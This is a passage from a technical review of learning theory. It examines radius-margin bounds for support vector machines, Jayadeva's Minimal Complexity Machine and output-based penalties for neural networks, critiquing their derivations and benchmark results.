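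Whether a bound that holds with high probability could match the ones for averages was open from 1974 until 2020. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) settled it in terms of the dimension, and Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, in terms of the margin. They proved that if the training data are separable, the support vector machine's true error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

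(R²/Δ²)/N + ln(1/δ)/N

where R and Δ are the radius and margin of the training data themselves. There is no logarithm of N, and nobody has to choose Δ in advance. This is the bound that Alon and colleagues had for their special learner, without the (ln N)², and it holds for the ordinary algorithm. It is also the best possible order for any learning method. Hanneke and Kontorovich proved the same bound for a perceptron that cycles through the data until it makes no more mistakes, so at this level of precision the theory gives no reason to prefer the wider margin.

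### Noisy labels

Most of the bounds for the perceptron and the support vector machine require separable data. Real labels are often noisy, meaning the same input can come with either label, and a soft-margin support vector machine then allows some examples to violate the margin. It minimizes λ‖w‖² plus an average penalty on examples whose output y(w·x) is less than 1. The penalty is either the shortfall or its square, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

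Steinwart's *Which data-dependent bounds are suitable for SVM's?* (2002) argued that when labels are noisy, many margin bounds can't predict error well at any sample size. For small samples the complexity term is too large, and for large samples the margin loss can be a poor estimate of the error. With the squared penalty and a flexible kernel, the output at an input x approaches 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the label +1 at x. Inputs with noisy labels therefore get outputs near zero even from the best possible classifier.

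In the simplest example, x is +1 or −1 and the label agrees with x 70% of the time. The best possible classifier errs 30% of the time, and the support vector machine finds it. But its outputs have size at most 0.4, so if we set the target margin at 0.5, every example falls short of it and the bound on the error rate exceeds 100% however much data we collect.

Bounds that hold for all margins at once largely resolve this. With a target margin of 0.3, the margin loss in the example drops to 30%, exactly the true error, and the complexity term still vanishes as N grows. More generally, if the target shrinks slowly with N, the only remaining excess comes from inputs whose two labels are equally likely. The plain (unsquared) penalty avoids most of the problem without this adjustment, since its outputs approach +1 or −1 wherever one label is more likely. For that penalty, Steinwart objected to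 the size of the complexity term. In the bound Steinwart examined, the term is about 10.7, or 1,070%, at a ratio of 100 and N = 60,000, while the corresponding Rademacher term is 8.2%.

Other parts of the objection still hold. Some bounds use the average squared penalty instead of the margin loss. With noise, that average settles at two to four times the lowest possible error, so better constants can't make these bounds accurate. Sparsity bounds have a similar problem, because with the squared penalty nearly every example from a noisy region becomes a support vector. If all inputs carry some noise, hardly any examples are left to act as a test set, and the bound on the error approaches 100%.

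## Choosing a linear or kernel classifier by minimizing the bound

The radius-margin ratio can also help choose between classifiers. This is less demanding than guaranteeing their accuracy, because a bound may far overestimate the error and still be lowest at the setting where the error is lowest.

If the features are fixed, a support vector machine minimizes R²/Δ², because the data determine R and training maximizes the margin Δ. But each kernel puts the data in a different feature space with a different R, so the margin alone isn't enough to choose a kernel. *Margin and Radius Based Multiple Kernel Learning* makes this objection to methods that combine several kernels by maximizing the margin.

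### Tuning a kernel on the ratio

Burges tried this on images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 training and 60,000 test examples. He varied the width σ of a Gaussian kernel and substituted the radius-margin bound on h into the VC error bound. The resulting error bound was about 100 times the measured error, but both were lowest at the same σ. For the digits 2 to 9, the σ² that minimized the bound was always smaller than the best one, but within a factor of two of it. The digit 1 was inconclusive. The fraction of support vectors gave a tighter bound, but it had no minimum in the range he tested, so he couldn't use it to choose σ.

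A theorem about the support vector machine itself supports this use of the ratio. As Chapelle, Vapnik and colleagues (2002), in *Choosing Multiple Parameters for Support Vector Machines*, state it,

average true error after training on N − 1 examples ≤ (1/N) × average of R²/Δ² over training sets of N examples

The bound comes from leave-one-out error instead of VC dimension, so it avoids the problem of a class that depends on the sample. The weight vector is a sum w = α₁y₁x₁ + … + α_Ny_Nx_N, in which only support vectors have α_i > 0. Suppose we remove support vector x_p and retrain, and the other support vectors stay the same. The output at x_p, multiplied by the label y_p, then falls from 1 to 1 − α_pS_p², where the "span" S_p is the distance from x_p to the nearest combination of the other support vectors whose coefficients add up to 1. A mistake therefore requires α_pS_p² ≥ 1, so the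 number of mistakes is at most the sum of all the α_pS_p². Since no span exceeds the diameter 2R and the α_i add up to ‖w‖² = 1/Δ², that sum is at most 4R²/Δ².

For hyperplanes through the origin, with R measured from the origin, the bound doesn't need the factor of 4. With a bias, the number of leave-one-out mistakes can exceed R²/Δ². In the earlier case of N balanced inputs that are far apart under a Gaussian kernel, R²/Δ² is N − 1, but all N inputs are misclassified when left out, because most of the remaining labels have the opposite sign. The factor of 4 doesn't affect tuning, because multiplying the bound by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

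Both parts of the ratio come from standard optimization problems:

‖w‖² = max over α of 2 Σ α_i − Σ α_iα_j y_iy_j K(x_i, x_j), with α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_iy_i = 0

R² = max over β of Σ β_i K(x_i, x_i) − Σ β_iβ_j K(x_i, x_j), with β_i ≥ 0 and Σ β_i = 1

Chapelle and colleagues prove that we can find how the ratio changes with a kernel parameter by differentiating K and treating the best α and β as constants. Their method trains a support vector machine, moves all the kernel parameters a small step in the direction that lowers R²‖w‖², and repeats. For noisy data, they penalize the squares of the margin violations. This is equivalent to adding 1/C to each K(x_i, x_i), so the penalty weight C becomes one more kernel parameter.

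The parameters σ and C were tuned on five benchmark data sets. The usual alternative to minimizing the bound is a grid search with five-fold cross-validation. Trying 10 values of each parameter gives 100 combinations, which takes 500 trainings per training set.

| Data set | Test error, grid search | Test error, R²/Δ² | Test error, span | Trainings needed, R²/Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.04% | 26.84% | 25.59% | 14.2 |
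| Diabetes | 23.53% | 23.25% | 23.19% | 12.2 |
| Heart | 15.95% | 15.92% | 16.13% | 9 |
| Thyroid | 4.80% | 4.62% | 4.56% | 3 |
| Titanic | 22.42% | 22.88% | 22.50% | 6.8 |

The differences in error are small compared with the variation between random splits of the data, so the gain is in computing time. The method matters more with many parameters, where a grid search is impossible. On postal digit images, using a separate scale for each of 16 blocks of pixels gave a test error of 9%, compared with 9.9% for the best single scale. With a scale for each of the 256 pixels, the method gave low weight to pixels near the border, as one would hope. On a leukaemia data set with 7,129 gene measurements and only 38 training patients, a standard support vector machine made one error on 34 test patients. The tuned machine made no errors with 30 genes and one error with a single gene.

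The position of the ratio's minimum is much more useful than the ratio's values. Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, plotted the ratio against the kernel width σ for postal digits with 317 training examples. The minimum was in the right place, but for some widths the ratio ran into the thousands, so dividing it by 317 gives a vacuous error bound above 1. They explain that with a wide kernel the data form a flat ellipsoid in feature space, and R reflects only its longest direction. Stretching the short directions until the data filled a box reduced the ratio to around a hundred or less, and its curve then resembled the test error. But this measures the radius by the largest coordinate instead of Euclidean length, and they say the change still needs a theoretical justification.

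Counting the support vectors with α_pS_p² ≥ 1 gave a curve almost identical to the test error. Vapnik and Chapelle (2000) prove in *Bounds on Error Expectation for Support Vector Machines* that the span is always smaller than the diameter of the sphere around the support vectors, and it can be much smaller. Chapelle and colleagues still recommend the ratio for tuning because the span estimate has more local minima and is harder to implement. The theorem covers only a kernel fixed in advance, so it gives no guarantee for the tuned classifier. Chapelle and colleagues leave a bound for the whole procedure to future work.

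### The Minimal Complexity Machine

Jayadeva (2014), in *Learning a hyperplane classifier by minimizing an exact bound on the VC dimension*, proposes a different quantity to minimize, which later became the basis of a training penalty for neural networks. For a hyperplane that separates the training data, let

τ = (largest |w·x_i + b|) / (smallest |w·x_i + b|)

over the training examples. (Jayadeva writes h for this ratio.) Dividing both by ‖w‖ shows that τ is the distance from the hyperplane to the farthest data point, divided by the margin. It is never below 1, and equals 1 if all the points are equally far from the hyperplane.

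Jayadeva relates τ to the radius-margin ratio by appending a coordinate equal to 1 to each point, so that the hyperplane passes through the origin, and taking R as the length of the longest data vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·x_i| ≤ ‖w‖R for every point. Dividing by the smallest |w·x_i|, which is Δ‖w‖, gives τ ≤ R/Δ.

With w and b scaled so that the smallest output is 1, the Minimal Complexity Machine solves

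minimize τ, subject to 1 ≤ y_i(w·x_i + b) ≤ τ for every i

The objective and the constraints are linear in w, b and τ, so this is a linear program, whereas a support vector machine needs a quadratic one. For data that no hyperplane separates, each example gets a slack q_i ≥ 0:

minimize τ + C Σ q_i, subject to 1 ≤ y_i(w·x_i + b) + q_i ≤ τ for every i

With slack, τ is no longer exactly a ratio of distances. The kernel version replaces w·x_i with λ₁K(x_1, x_i) + … + λ_NK(x_N, x_i) and searches over the λ_j. The support vectors are the examples with λ_j ≠ 0.

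Minimizing the bound can give a different hyperplane from the support vector machine. Suppose there is a negative point at (−1, 0) and positive points at (1, 0) and (5, 4). The smallest circle around them has R² = 13. The widest-margin line is the vertical axis, with Δ = 1. The points are at distances 1, 1 and 5 from it, so τ = 5. The Minimal Complexity Machine finds the diagonal line through the origin, with w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The outputs are −1, 1 and 1, so τ = 1, but the margin is 0.71.

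| | Δ | τ² | R²/Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1 | 25 | 13 |
| Minimal Complexity Machine | 0.71 | 1 | 26 |

Reducing τ² from 25 to 1 doubles the radius-margin ratio. The point at (5, 4), which was 5 units from the boundary, is now 0.71 units from it. For fixed features, no hyperplane has a smaller ratio than the support vector machine's, so whenever the two methods choose different hyperplanes, the Minimal Complexity Machine's is worse by Vapnik's measure.

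### Is the bound exact?

Jayadeva claims that there are positive constants α and β with

ατ² ≤ h ≤ βτ²

and calls τ² an exact bound on the VC dimension h. Read literally, for one data set this is trivial, because any two positive numbers satisfy it for some α and β. To be useful, the same constants must work for all data sets.

The argument for it is that τ² and h must be of the same order because both lie between 1 and 1 + R²/Δ². This doesn't follow, because if R²/Δ² is 100, τ² could be 1 and h could be 101.

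No β works for all data sets. If the data are the k corners of a regular simplex, with k even and half the corners labelled +1, the widest-margin hyperplane is equally far from every corner, so τ = 1. But R²/Δ² = k − 1 and, as in the proof of Vapnik's theorem, hyperplanes with that margin can shatter all k corners, so h = k. Hence β would have to be at least k for every even k.

The other inequality holds if the dimension d of the space is at least R²/Δ². Two points in a ball of radius R are at most 2R apart, so a hyperplane with data on both sides has τ < 2R/Δ. When d is that large, h is greater than R²/Δ², and therefore greater than τ²/4. Jayadeva assumes that d is large, but τ²/4 is then a lower bound on h, so minimizing it doesn't limit h.

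Vapnik's R is the radius of a sphere that can be centred anywhere, while Jayadeva measures R from the origin. Moving all the data 1,000 units away from the origin increases Jayadeva's R but changes neither h nor τ. Abe (2022), in *Development of high generalization classifiers by controlling margin distributions*, notes that the smallest sphere is not usually centred at the origin. Abe suspects that the method may not need the sphere to be centred there, since the final program involves only distances from the hyperplane, but leaves the question open.

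The VC dimension is a property of a class of classifiers, so even an exact bound would not describe one trained classifier. A single hyperplane gives any set of points only one labelling, so its VC dimension is 0. Jayadeva, Chandra and colleagues (2014) write in *Learning a hyperplane regressor by minimizing an exact bound on the VC dimension* that minimizing τ² finds a learning machine with a small VC dimension. They must be referring to the VC dimension of some class of similar hyperplanes.

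The natural candidate, the class of hyperplanes whose τ is below some limit, has VC dimension d + 1 for any limit above 1, the same as unrestricted hyperplanes. Given d + 1 points in general position with any labels, the d + 1 equations w·x_i + b = y_i have a solution in the d weights and b. If both labels occur, this solution is a hyperplane at the same distance from every point, so τ = 1. If all the labels agree, a hyperplane far enough away has τ as close to 1 as we like. A limit on R²/Δ² does lower h, though choosing that limit after seeing the data brings back the problem of a class that depends on the sample.

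The same argument applies to the kernel version. With a Gaussian kernel, the feature vectors of distinct inputs are linearly independent, so some choice of the λ_j gives an output of exactly y_i at every training input. The objective then takes its lowest possible value, with τ = 1 and no slack. The minimum is therefore 1 for random labels as well as for true ones. By contrast, R²/Δ² is about 1 for two tight, distant clusters with one label each, and it can grow without limit if inputs with opposite labels lie close together.

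### What the benchmarks found

Jayadeva compared the Minimal Complexity Machine with support vector machines on 25 small data sets, most of them from a public repository, with 85 to 1,567 examples each. Accuracy was averaged over five-fold cross-validation. With linear classifiers, the Minimal Complexity Machine was more accurate on 23 data sets and tied on two. With Gaussian kernels, it was more accurate on all 25 and always used fewer support vectors. On eight data sets, it used less than a tenth as many.

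| Data set | Accuracy, Minimal Complexity Machine | Accuracy, support vector machine | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 98.3% | 93.9% | 10 against 483 |
| Seed | 97.1% | 91.9% | 11 against 52 |
| Heart | 84.4% | 83.7% | 10 against 125 |
| Transfusion | 77.0% | 76.7% | 6 against 302 |
| Promoters | 84.9% | 75.6% | 82 against 84 |

Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between folds, and the comparison may not have been fair. Jayadeva describes a grid search for the Minimal Complexity Machine's settings but does not say how the support vector machine's were chosen. The support vector machine ran on a general-purpose solver that took over 40 minutes on one data set of 100 examples, which suggests that the solver was working poorly. The results in the regression paper raise a similar doubt. On its yacht data, the kernel version of the new method had a mean squared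 error of 0.97, against 159 for a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which was hardly better than the 162 for a linear support vector machine.

The reported values of τ are also inconsistent with an exact bound. On the "balance" data, the linear machine had an average τ of 16.6, whose square is 276, but hyperplanes in four dimensions have a VC dimension of only 5. On the data about Indian liver patients, the linear machine reached τ = 1.00 in every fold, which a constant classifier also attains in the version with slack. Both linear methods had an accuracy of 71.35% there, close to the 71.4% of patients (416 of 583) who have the same label. Most of the kernel values are above the program's true minimum of 1, up to 8.80, so they probably reflect numerical limits or details of the implementation.

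Abe independently tested the methods on ten multiclass problems, choosing every method's settings by cross-validation on the training data and measuring accuracy on separate test data. The Minimal Complexity Machine averaged 96.67% and the standard support vector machine 97.04%. Most of the difference came from a thyroid data set, where the Minimal Complexity Machine was 3.2 percentage points worse, and the two were nearly equal on the others. Abe also found that the program had convergence problems, which he traced to the lack of a term that keeps the weights small.

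He therefore combined the two methods by adding a penalty to the support vector machine's usual objective, based on the largest distance from the hyperplane. The best combined machine averaged 97.18% accuracy, 0.14 percentage points above the standard support vector machine, and was more accurate on six of the ten problems. Keeping the farthest points close to the hyperplane may help a little when combined with a wide margin, though training sometimes took much longer.

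## A training penalty for neural networks derived from the bound

The last layer of a neural network classifier is a hyperplane. The earlier layers turn each input into a vector v of features, and the last layer computes w·v + b and takes the sign. *Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Low Model Complexity* (Jayadeva, Pant and colleagues, 2017) applies the bound for "fat margin hyperplane classifiers" to this last layer and derives a penalty, the sum of the squared values of w·v + b. The paper calls a network trained with this penalty a Low Complexity Neural Network.

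### From the margin to the squared outputs

Let s_i = w·v_i + b be the last layer's output for training example i, before any function that squeezes it into a fixed range. (The paper calls this the net input.) The dimension d is now the number of features, and R and Δ are the radius and margin of the feature vectors. Suppose the earlier layers stay fixed and the margin is at least some positive Δ₀. Vapnik's theorem then applies to the last layer, and Jayadeva and colleagues write it as

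h ≤ 1 + min(4R²/Δ₀², d)

Their margin is the half-width of the strip, so the factor of 4 is unnecessary. This h applies only to the last layer. The VC dimension of a whole network is far larger, and grows roughly as W × L according to the nearly tight bounds quoted in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

The derivation then replaces the ratio with something that is easy to compute during training:

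1. Append a coordinate equal to 1 to each feature vector, so that b becomes one of the weights. R is now the length of the longest feature vector. The margin is the smallest |s_i| divided by ‖w‖, so R²/Δ² = R²‖w‖² / (smallest s_i²).
2. Every example lies at least Δ₀ from the hyperplane, so ‖w‖² ≤ s_i²/Δ₀² for each i. Averaging over the examples gives ‖w‖² ≤ (s₁² + … + s_N²)/(NΔ₀²).
3. Assume that the network fits its training labels well enough for every |s_i| to be at least some θ. If the network passes s_i through the tanh function and training aims for ±0.9, for example, θ is about 1.47.

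Together these steps give

R²/Δ² ≤ [R²/(NΔ₀²θ²)] × (s₁² + … + s_N²)

With C = 4R²/(NΔ₀²θ²), the theorem becomes

h ≤ 1 + min(C (s₁² + … + s_N²), d)

Jayadeva and colleagues call C a constant and train the network to minimize

training loss + C (s₁² + … + s_N²)

A network that distinguishes K classes has K outputs, and the penalty sums their squares. In practice, the user tunes C.

They also extend the penalty to the hidden layers, where it applies to each neuron's weighted sum before the activation function. The full loss also includes a weight decay term, which penalizes squared weights. They say that the extension makes the hidden layers sparse when the activation function is ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), because it pushes the weighted sums towards zero.

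The bound does not support this extension. A hidden neuron has no labels to separate, so it has no margin in the theorem's sense, and nothing keeps its weighted sums at least θ away from zero. The sparsity argument is also doubtful, because a ReLU neuron with a weighted sum of −3 already outputs zero, yet the penalty pulls that sum up towards zero as strongly as it pulls a sum of +3 down.

### What shrinking the outputs does

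The bound on R²/Δ² is a product of two factors:

(R²/Δ₀²) × (average of s_i²/θ²)

Step 3 assumed that every |s_i| is at least θ, so the second factor is at least 1 and the final bound is at least as large as the initial 4R²/Δ₀². Shrinking the outputs reduces only the second factor, which the derivation introduced. At best, this returns the bound to 4R²/Δ₀², since R and Δ₀ are both inside the "constant" C.

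The penalty can even favour the hyperplane with the worse ratio. This happens with the three points from the comparison with the Minimal Complexity Machine, which are a negative point at (−1, 0) and positive points at (1, 0) and (5, 4). The outputs are −1, 1 and 5 for the vertical axis, and −1, 1 and 1 for the diagonal line. With the extra coordinate appended, R² is 42. The diagonal has the smaller margin, 0.71, so we use it as Δ₀ for both lines, with θ = 1.

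| | Sum of squared outputs | Derived bound on R²/Δ² | Actual R²/Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis | 27 | 756 | 42 |
| Diagonal line | 3 | 84 | 84 |

Moving from the first line to the second cuts the penalty and the derived bound by a factor of nine, while the ratio doubles. (The plane's two dimensions limit h to 3 anyway, so the example only shows how the quantities move.)

The argument still fails when the network can also change its features. If a feature has zero weight in the last layer, the earlier layers can make it arbitrarily large, which increases R without limit but doesn't change the penalty. If the earlier layers halve every feature and b also halves, the outputs and the penalty shrink, but R and Δ shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

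Another problem is that the penalty is smallest when every output is zero, while its derivation requires outputs of at least θ. Only the training loss keeps the outputs away from zero, and it does not guarantee this for every example. The usual loss for several classes converts outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between outputs, so a network can confidently predict a class whose own output is exactly zero.

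### Weight decay and confidence penalties

Weight decay is more directly linked to the margin, because penalizing ‖w‖² penalizes 1/Δ² when the smallest |s_i| is 1.

For a hyperplane through the origin, the average of s_i² is a weighted version of ‖w‖², in which each direction of w counts in proportion to the mean square of the features in that direction. If the features are uncorrelated and equally large, penalizing the squared outputs is the same as penalizing ‖w‖², up to a constant factor. Otherwise, the output penalty allows large weights on small features, and these weights can make the margin much smaller.

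Suppose two examples with opposite labels have the feature vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and w = (1, 1). The outputs are 2 and −2, and R²/Δ² is 1, its lowest possible value. If we divide the first feature by 10 and multiply its weight by 10, the outputs stay the same and the output penalty remains 8, but the ratio rises from 1 to 25.5. Weight decay would heavily penalize this change, because ‖w‖² rises from 2 to 101.

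The output penalty does limit confidence. The usual loss for a correctly classified example keeps falling as its output grows, so training on separable data keeps pushing the outputs up. With two classes and a penalty of 0.01s² per example, the sum of the loss and the penalty is lowest at an output of about 2.8, or a predicted probability of about 94%. Beyond that point, the penalty rises faster than the loss falls.

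Jayadeva and colleagues note that the output penalty resembles one that Pereyra and colleagues proposed in 2017, which targets predictions that put nearly all the probability on one class. In *Effect of Various Regularizers on Model Complexities of Neural Networks* (2019), Sharma, Yadav and colleagues also describe the output penalty as a confidence penalty. They compare it to DARC1, which adds up the absolute outputs for each class and penalizes the largest total.

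That second paper states "without proof" the stronger bound that the VC dimension of a neural network is at most the sum of its squared outputs, with no constant. This can't be right, because dividing w and b by 1,000 changes none of the network's decisions but divides the sum by a million. With a large enough divisor, we can make the sum as small as we like for any finite training set.

The same paper tests several penalties by adding random noise of increasing strength to the training data and measuring accuracy on clean test data. The experiments use a small convolutional network on four data sets and a much larger one on CIFAR-10. The researchers report that weight decay led to simpler models and better generalization, followed by DARC1, while a method that limits how much each layer can stretch its input had the highest test accuracy. They do not name the output penalty among the best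 methods. However, they measured simplicity by the size of the weights, which weight decay reduces by design.

### The original experiments

Jayadeva and colleagues first tried the penalty on small data sets from a public repository. They report using 32, but their results table lists 31, with between 100 and 130,064 examples each. They compared a penalized network with one hidden layer to linear and Gaussian-kernel support vector machines, both versions of the Minimal Complexity Machine, and a similar network with a conventional regularizer. They chose every method's settings by grid search and averaged the accuracies over ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation.

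The penalized network was the most accurate on 21 of the 31 data sets, and the kernel version of the Minimal Complexity Machine on nine. The most informative comparison is with the conventional network, since the two have the same form. The penalized network was more accurate than the conventional one on 29 data sets, and its accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher on average across all 31.

Some of the baselines look poorly tuned. On a data set of 20,000 letter images, the Gaussian-kernel support vector machine had 82.2% accuracy and the linear one had 84.2%. A very wide Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a linear classifier, so a thorough search should have at least roughly matched the linear result. The paper describes only training and validation parts for each split, so the reported accuracies may have been measured on the same data used for the grid search.

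The experiments on larger networks used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. The penalty was added to the final layer of three well-known architectures that already used weight decay (in GoogLeNet, to all three classifier layers). Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which all of its first five guesses are wrong.

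| Network | Top-1 error without penalty | Top-1 error with penalty | Top-5 error without penalty | Top-5 error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.2% | 42.1% | 19.8% | 18.3% |
| VGG-19 | 31.5% | 30.2% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.3% | 29.8% | 11.0% | 10.2% |

With 50,000 images, top-1 error varies by only about 0.2 points depending on which images are chosen, so the gains of 1.1 to 1.5 points are probably real for these particular networks. But the paper reports no repeated runs and gives results for the best penalty strength, so some of the gain could come from picking the best of several attempts.

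The CIFAR-10 experiment is more revealing, because it combines the penalty with other methods. One is dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and another is batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values within every batch of examples. All the networks used weight decay. The table gives the test accuracy of a small convolutional network:

| Also used | No penalty | Penalty on last layer | Penalty on all layers |
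|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 76.5% | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| Dropout | 76.8% | 77.9% | 74.1% |
| Batch normalization | 78.1% | not tested | 78.0% |
| Both | 79.1% | not tested | 78.7% |

On its own, the penalty raised test accuracy by about three points. It gave no gain with batch normalization, and applying it to all layers lowered accuracy by 2.7 points with dropout. Dropout and batch normalization together reached 79.1% without the penalty, within half a point of the best result. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every combination scored between 97.8% and 98.5%, too narrow a range to distinguish the methods.

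The all-layer penalty also cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 10.3 points to 1.0. About two thirds of that reduction came from a worse fit, as training accuracy fell from 86.9% to 80.7%, so the smaller gap is weaker evidence of lower capacity than it seems. The last-layer penalty, the only version the theorem could justify, had nearly the same test accuracy but left a gap of 8.7 points. Its training accuracy was 88.1%, higher than without the penalty, so it seems to have also helped the network fit the data.

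Jayadeva and colleagues offer a reason for that unrelated to VC dimension. Functions such as tanh are nearly flat for large inputs, so a neuron with a large weighted sum passes back almost no training signal. Keeping the sums small avoids the flat regions and can speed up learning. After 170 rounds of training on MNIST, they report an error of 0.84% with the penalty and 0.94% without it, a difference of about ten images out of 10,000.

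They also tried the penalty in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input through a small set of features. Classifiers trained on those features reached 98.1% accuracy on MNIST when the autoencoder was trained with the penalty and 97.9% when it was trained without it. Reproducing an image does not involve the margin of a hyperplane, so a gain here would not support the derivation either.

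None of these experiments tests the theory directly, because the paper reports accuracies, training times and gradients, but not the radius or margin of the features with and without the penalty. We would expect the accuracy gains if limiting the outputs helps for any reason, such as the confidence penalty or the better training signal.

### Pruning and quantization

In *Smaller Models, Better Generalization* (Sharma, Dubey and colleagues, 2019), Sharma and Jayadeva's group used the penalty to make networks smaller. They removed the smallest weights from trained networks and stored the rest with fewer bits. They also trained the same small CIFAR-10 architecture again, which partly checks the earlier results. Test accuracy was 73% without regularization and 77% with either weight decay or the all-layer penalty alone. Adding the all-layer penalty to weight decay left accuracy at 77%, so the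 three-point gain from 2017 did not reappear. Adding the last-layer penalty to weight decay instead raised it to 79%, much as before.

On a deeper, 40-layer network, even the last-layer penalty didn't help. When the network used dropout and weight decay, accuracy was 92.4% with or without the penalty. When it used only weight decay, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.5% with the penalty.

On the small CIFAR-10 network, weight decay alone gave a much sparser network than weight decay with the penalty, contrary to the paper's claim that the penalty gives the sparsest networks. After pruning, the network trained with weight decay alone kept about one weight in seven and lost about one point of accuracy. With the penalty also applied to the last layer, the network kept about one weight in four, and with the penalty applied to all layers, it kept about one in two.

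The penalty's advantage in fully connected networks is smaller than the paper's count suggests. On ten data sets, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, methods that included the penalty had the best compression on nine by that count, but five of the nine are exact ties with plain weight decay or with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. On four of those five, adding the output penalty to weight decay also left the accuracy unchanged to three digits, which suggests that the tuning chose a penalty too weak to have an effect.

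On the w8a data set, pruning a network with three hidden layers gave a compression ratio of 5,063. The network started with 20,252 weights and biases, so pruning left four. All six pruned networks of this depth had a final accuracy between 97.0% and 97.5% on w8a, whatever their regularizer. Most likely, w8a has very few examples of one class, and the sparsest network gave almost every example the same label.

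The 2017 paper reported that adding the output penalty and weight decay together raised a fully connected network's accuracy on the "protein" data set from 61.7% to 67.3%, but it gave no result for weight decay alone. In the 2019 experiments, weight decay alone raised accuracy from 61.7% to 67.6%, and adding the output penalty made no difference. Weight decay probably explains the earlier gain, although the two papers used different training losses.

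Sharma and colleagues derive the penalty again, by a different route. They scale w so that the smallest output is 1, which makes R/Δ equal to R‖w‖, and then use

R‖w‖ ≤ R² + ‖w‖²

This is correct for any two numbers. The derivation then replaces R with the largest distance from a data point to the hyperplane, on the grounds that this distance is greater than the radius. But for a hyperplane through the origin, the distance is at most the radius, because a point can't be farther from the hyperplane than it is from the origin. In the earlier four-point example, the radius is 5 and every point is 3 units from the line. The step therefore fails. Only this step brings the squared outputs into the formula, which would otherwise call for small features and small weights.

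The paper's argument about storing weights with fewer bits has a similar weakness. The argument is that rounding weights towards zero lowers the bound because it shrinks both the weights and the outputs, but rounding can make an output larger. For example, with weights of 1 and −0.9 and both features equal to 1, the output is 0.1. Rounding the second weight to −0.5 raises the output to 0.5.

### A radius-margin bound for deep networks

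Sharma, Jayadeva and Soman (2018), in *Radius-margin bounds for deep neural networks*, tried to bring the other layers into the bound. They take R to be the radius of the raw inputs, measured from the origin. For a network with P hidden layers of ReLU neurons, let d_k be the number of neurons in layer k, A_k a limit on the length of the weight vector entering any of them, and A_out a limit on the length of the last layer's weight vector. Their theorem states

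h ≤ R² A_out² × (d₁A₁²) × … × (d_PA_P²)

The proof first applies the random-sign argument for hyperplanes through the origin to the feature vectors. This shows that the number of points the last layer can shatter is at most A_out² times the largest squared length of a feature vector. The proof then bounds that squared length one layer at a time. A ReLU neuron's output is at most A_k times the length of its input vector, so a layer of d_k neurons multiplies the squared length by at most d_kA_k².

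The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, but the bound can still be very large. If each layer has 100 neurons with weight vectors of length 1, three hidden layers multiply the bound by a million. If every d_kA_k² is below 1, adding layers lowers the bound.

The proof has a gap in its first part. The random-sign argument works because the products of different labels average to zero while the feature vectors stay the same. But a whole network that shatters a set of points can use different hidden weights, and so different feature vectors, for each labelling, in which case the terms need not cancel. The proof therefore covers only a last layer on top of fixed features, although the theorem is about the whole network.

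The paper uses the same method to explain why dropout helps. If each neuron in a layer stays on with probability p, the expected squared length of the layer's output is multiplied by p, and so is the bound. For a network with three hidden layers and p = 0.5 on the inputs and every hidden layer, this reduces the bound to a sixteenth. The reduction comes entirely from the shorter feature vectors. Many implementations of dropout multiply the remaining outputs by 1/p to compensate for the missing neurons, which changes the factor in the bound from p to 1/p, so dropout would raise the bound.

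The researchers derive similar formulas for DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of neurons, and for residual networks, whose layers add their result to their input. The bound for residual networks grows exponentially with the number of such layers in a block. The researchers did not test experimentally whether any of these bounds follow the test error.

### Penalizing the radius and the weights directly

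Jimeno Yepes (2022), in *Hyperplane bounds for neural feature mappings*, penalizes the two parts of the ratio themselves. The loss adds

α‖w‖² + β (‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_N‖²)

to the usual training loss, where v_i is again the feature vector of example i.

This penalty is much closer to the radius-margin ratio than the squared outputs are. A network can multiply all its features by a constant and divide w by the same constant without changing its outputs. Training tends towards the scale that minimizes the sum, where the two terms are equal. The sum is then proportional to ‖w‖ times the root-mean-square feature length. If the smallest output is 1, this product is R/Δ with the root-mean-square feature length in place of R, so a single outlying feature vector matters less than it does in Vapnik's bound.

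The paper motivates the penalty with the bound on a support vector machine's average error. That bound doesn't cover features learned from the same examples used to train the classifier, just as it doesn't cover a kernel tuned on them, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the neural network.

Jimeno Yepes tested the penalty on MNIST with a small convolutional network, training on between 1% and 100% of the images and repeating each run five times. With the standard loss, the test accuracies were:

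| Share of training images | No penalty | Dropout | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.5% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| 100% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The gain is large with 600 images and almost nothing with all 60,000. The paper notes that the VC bound predicts this pattern, since the confidence term matters less as N grows. But dropout, which was not derived from the bound, shows the same pattern and nearly the same gain, so we can't tell from the pattern whether the ratio is responsible. Random changes to the training images, such as small rotations, helped more than either method, giving 95.8% accuracy with the smallest training set. Adding the penalty raised that to 96.8%.

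On CIFAR-10, with the much larger VGG-19 network, the penalty made no clear difference at any training set size. With 1% of the images, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 29.7%, but it varied by more than 1.5 points between runs. With all the images, accuracy was 81.2% with or without the penalty. Jimeno Yepes also found that the radius and the weights in these experiments varied much less between training runs with the penalty than without it.

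## Why a bound on the last layer does not bound the network

The output penalty came from a bound on the last layer with the earlier layers held fixed. Jayadeva and colleagues also state a theorem that the whole network's VC dimension is at most d + 1, whatever the number of layers, where d is the number of neurons in the last hidden layer. They assume that every neuron uses a continuous activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU or tanh.

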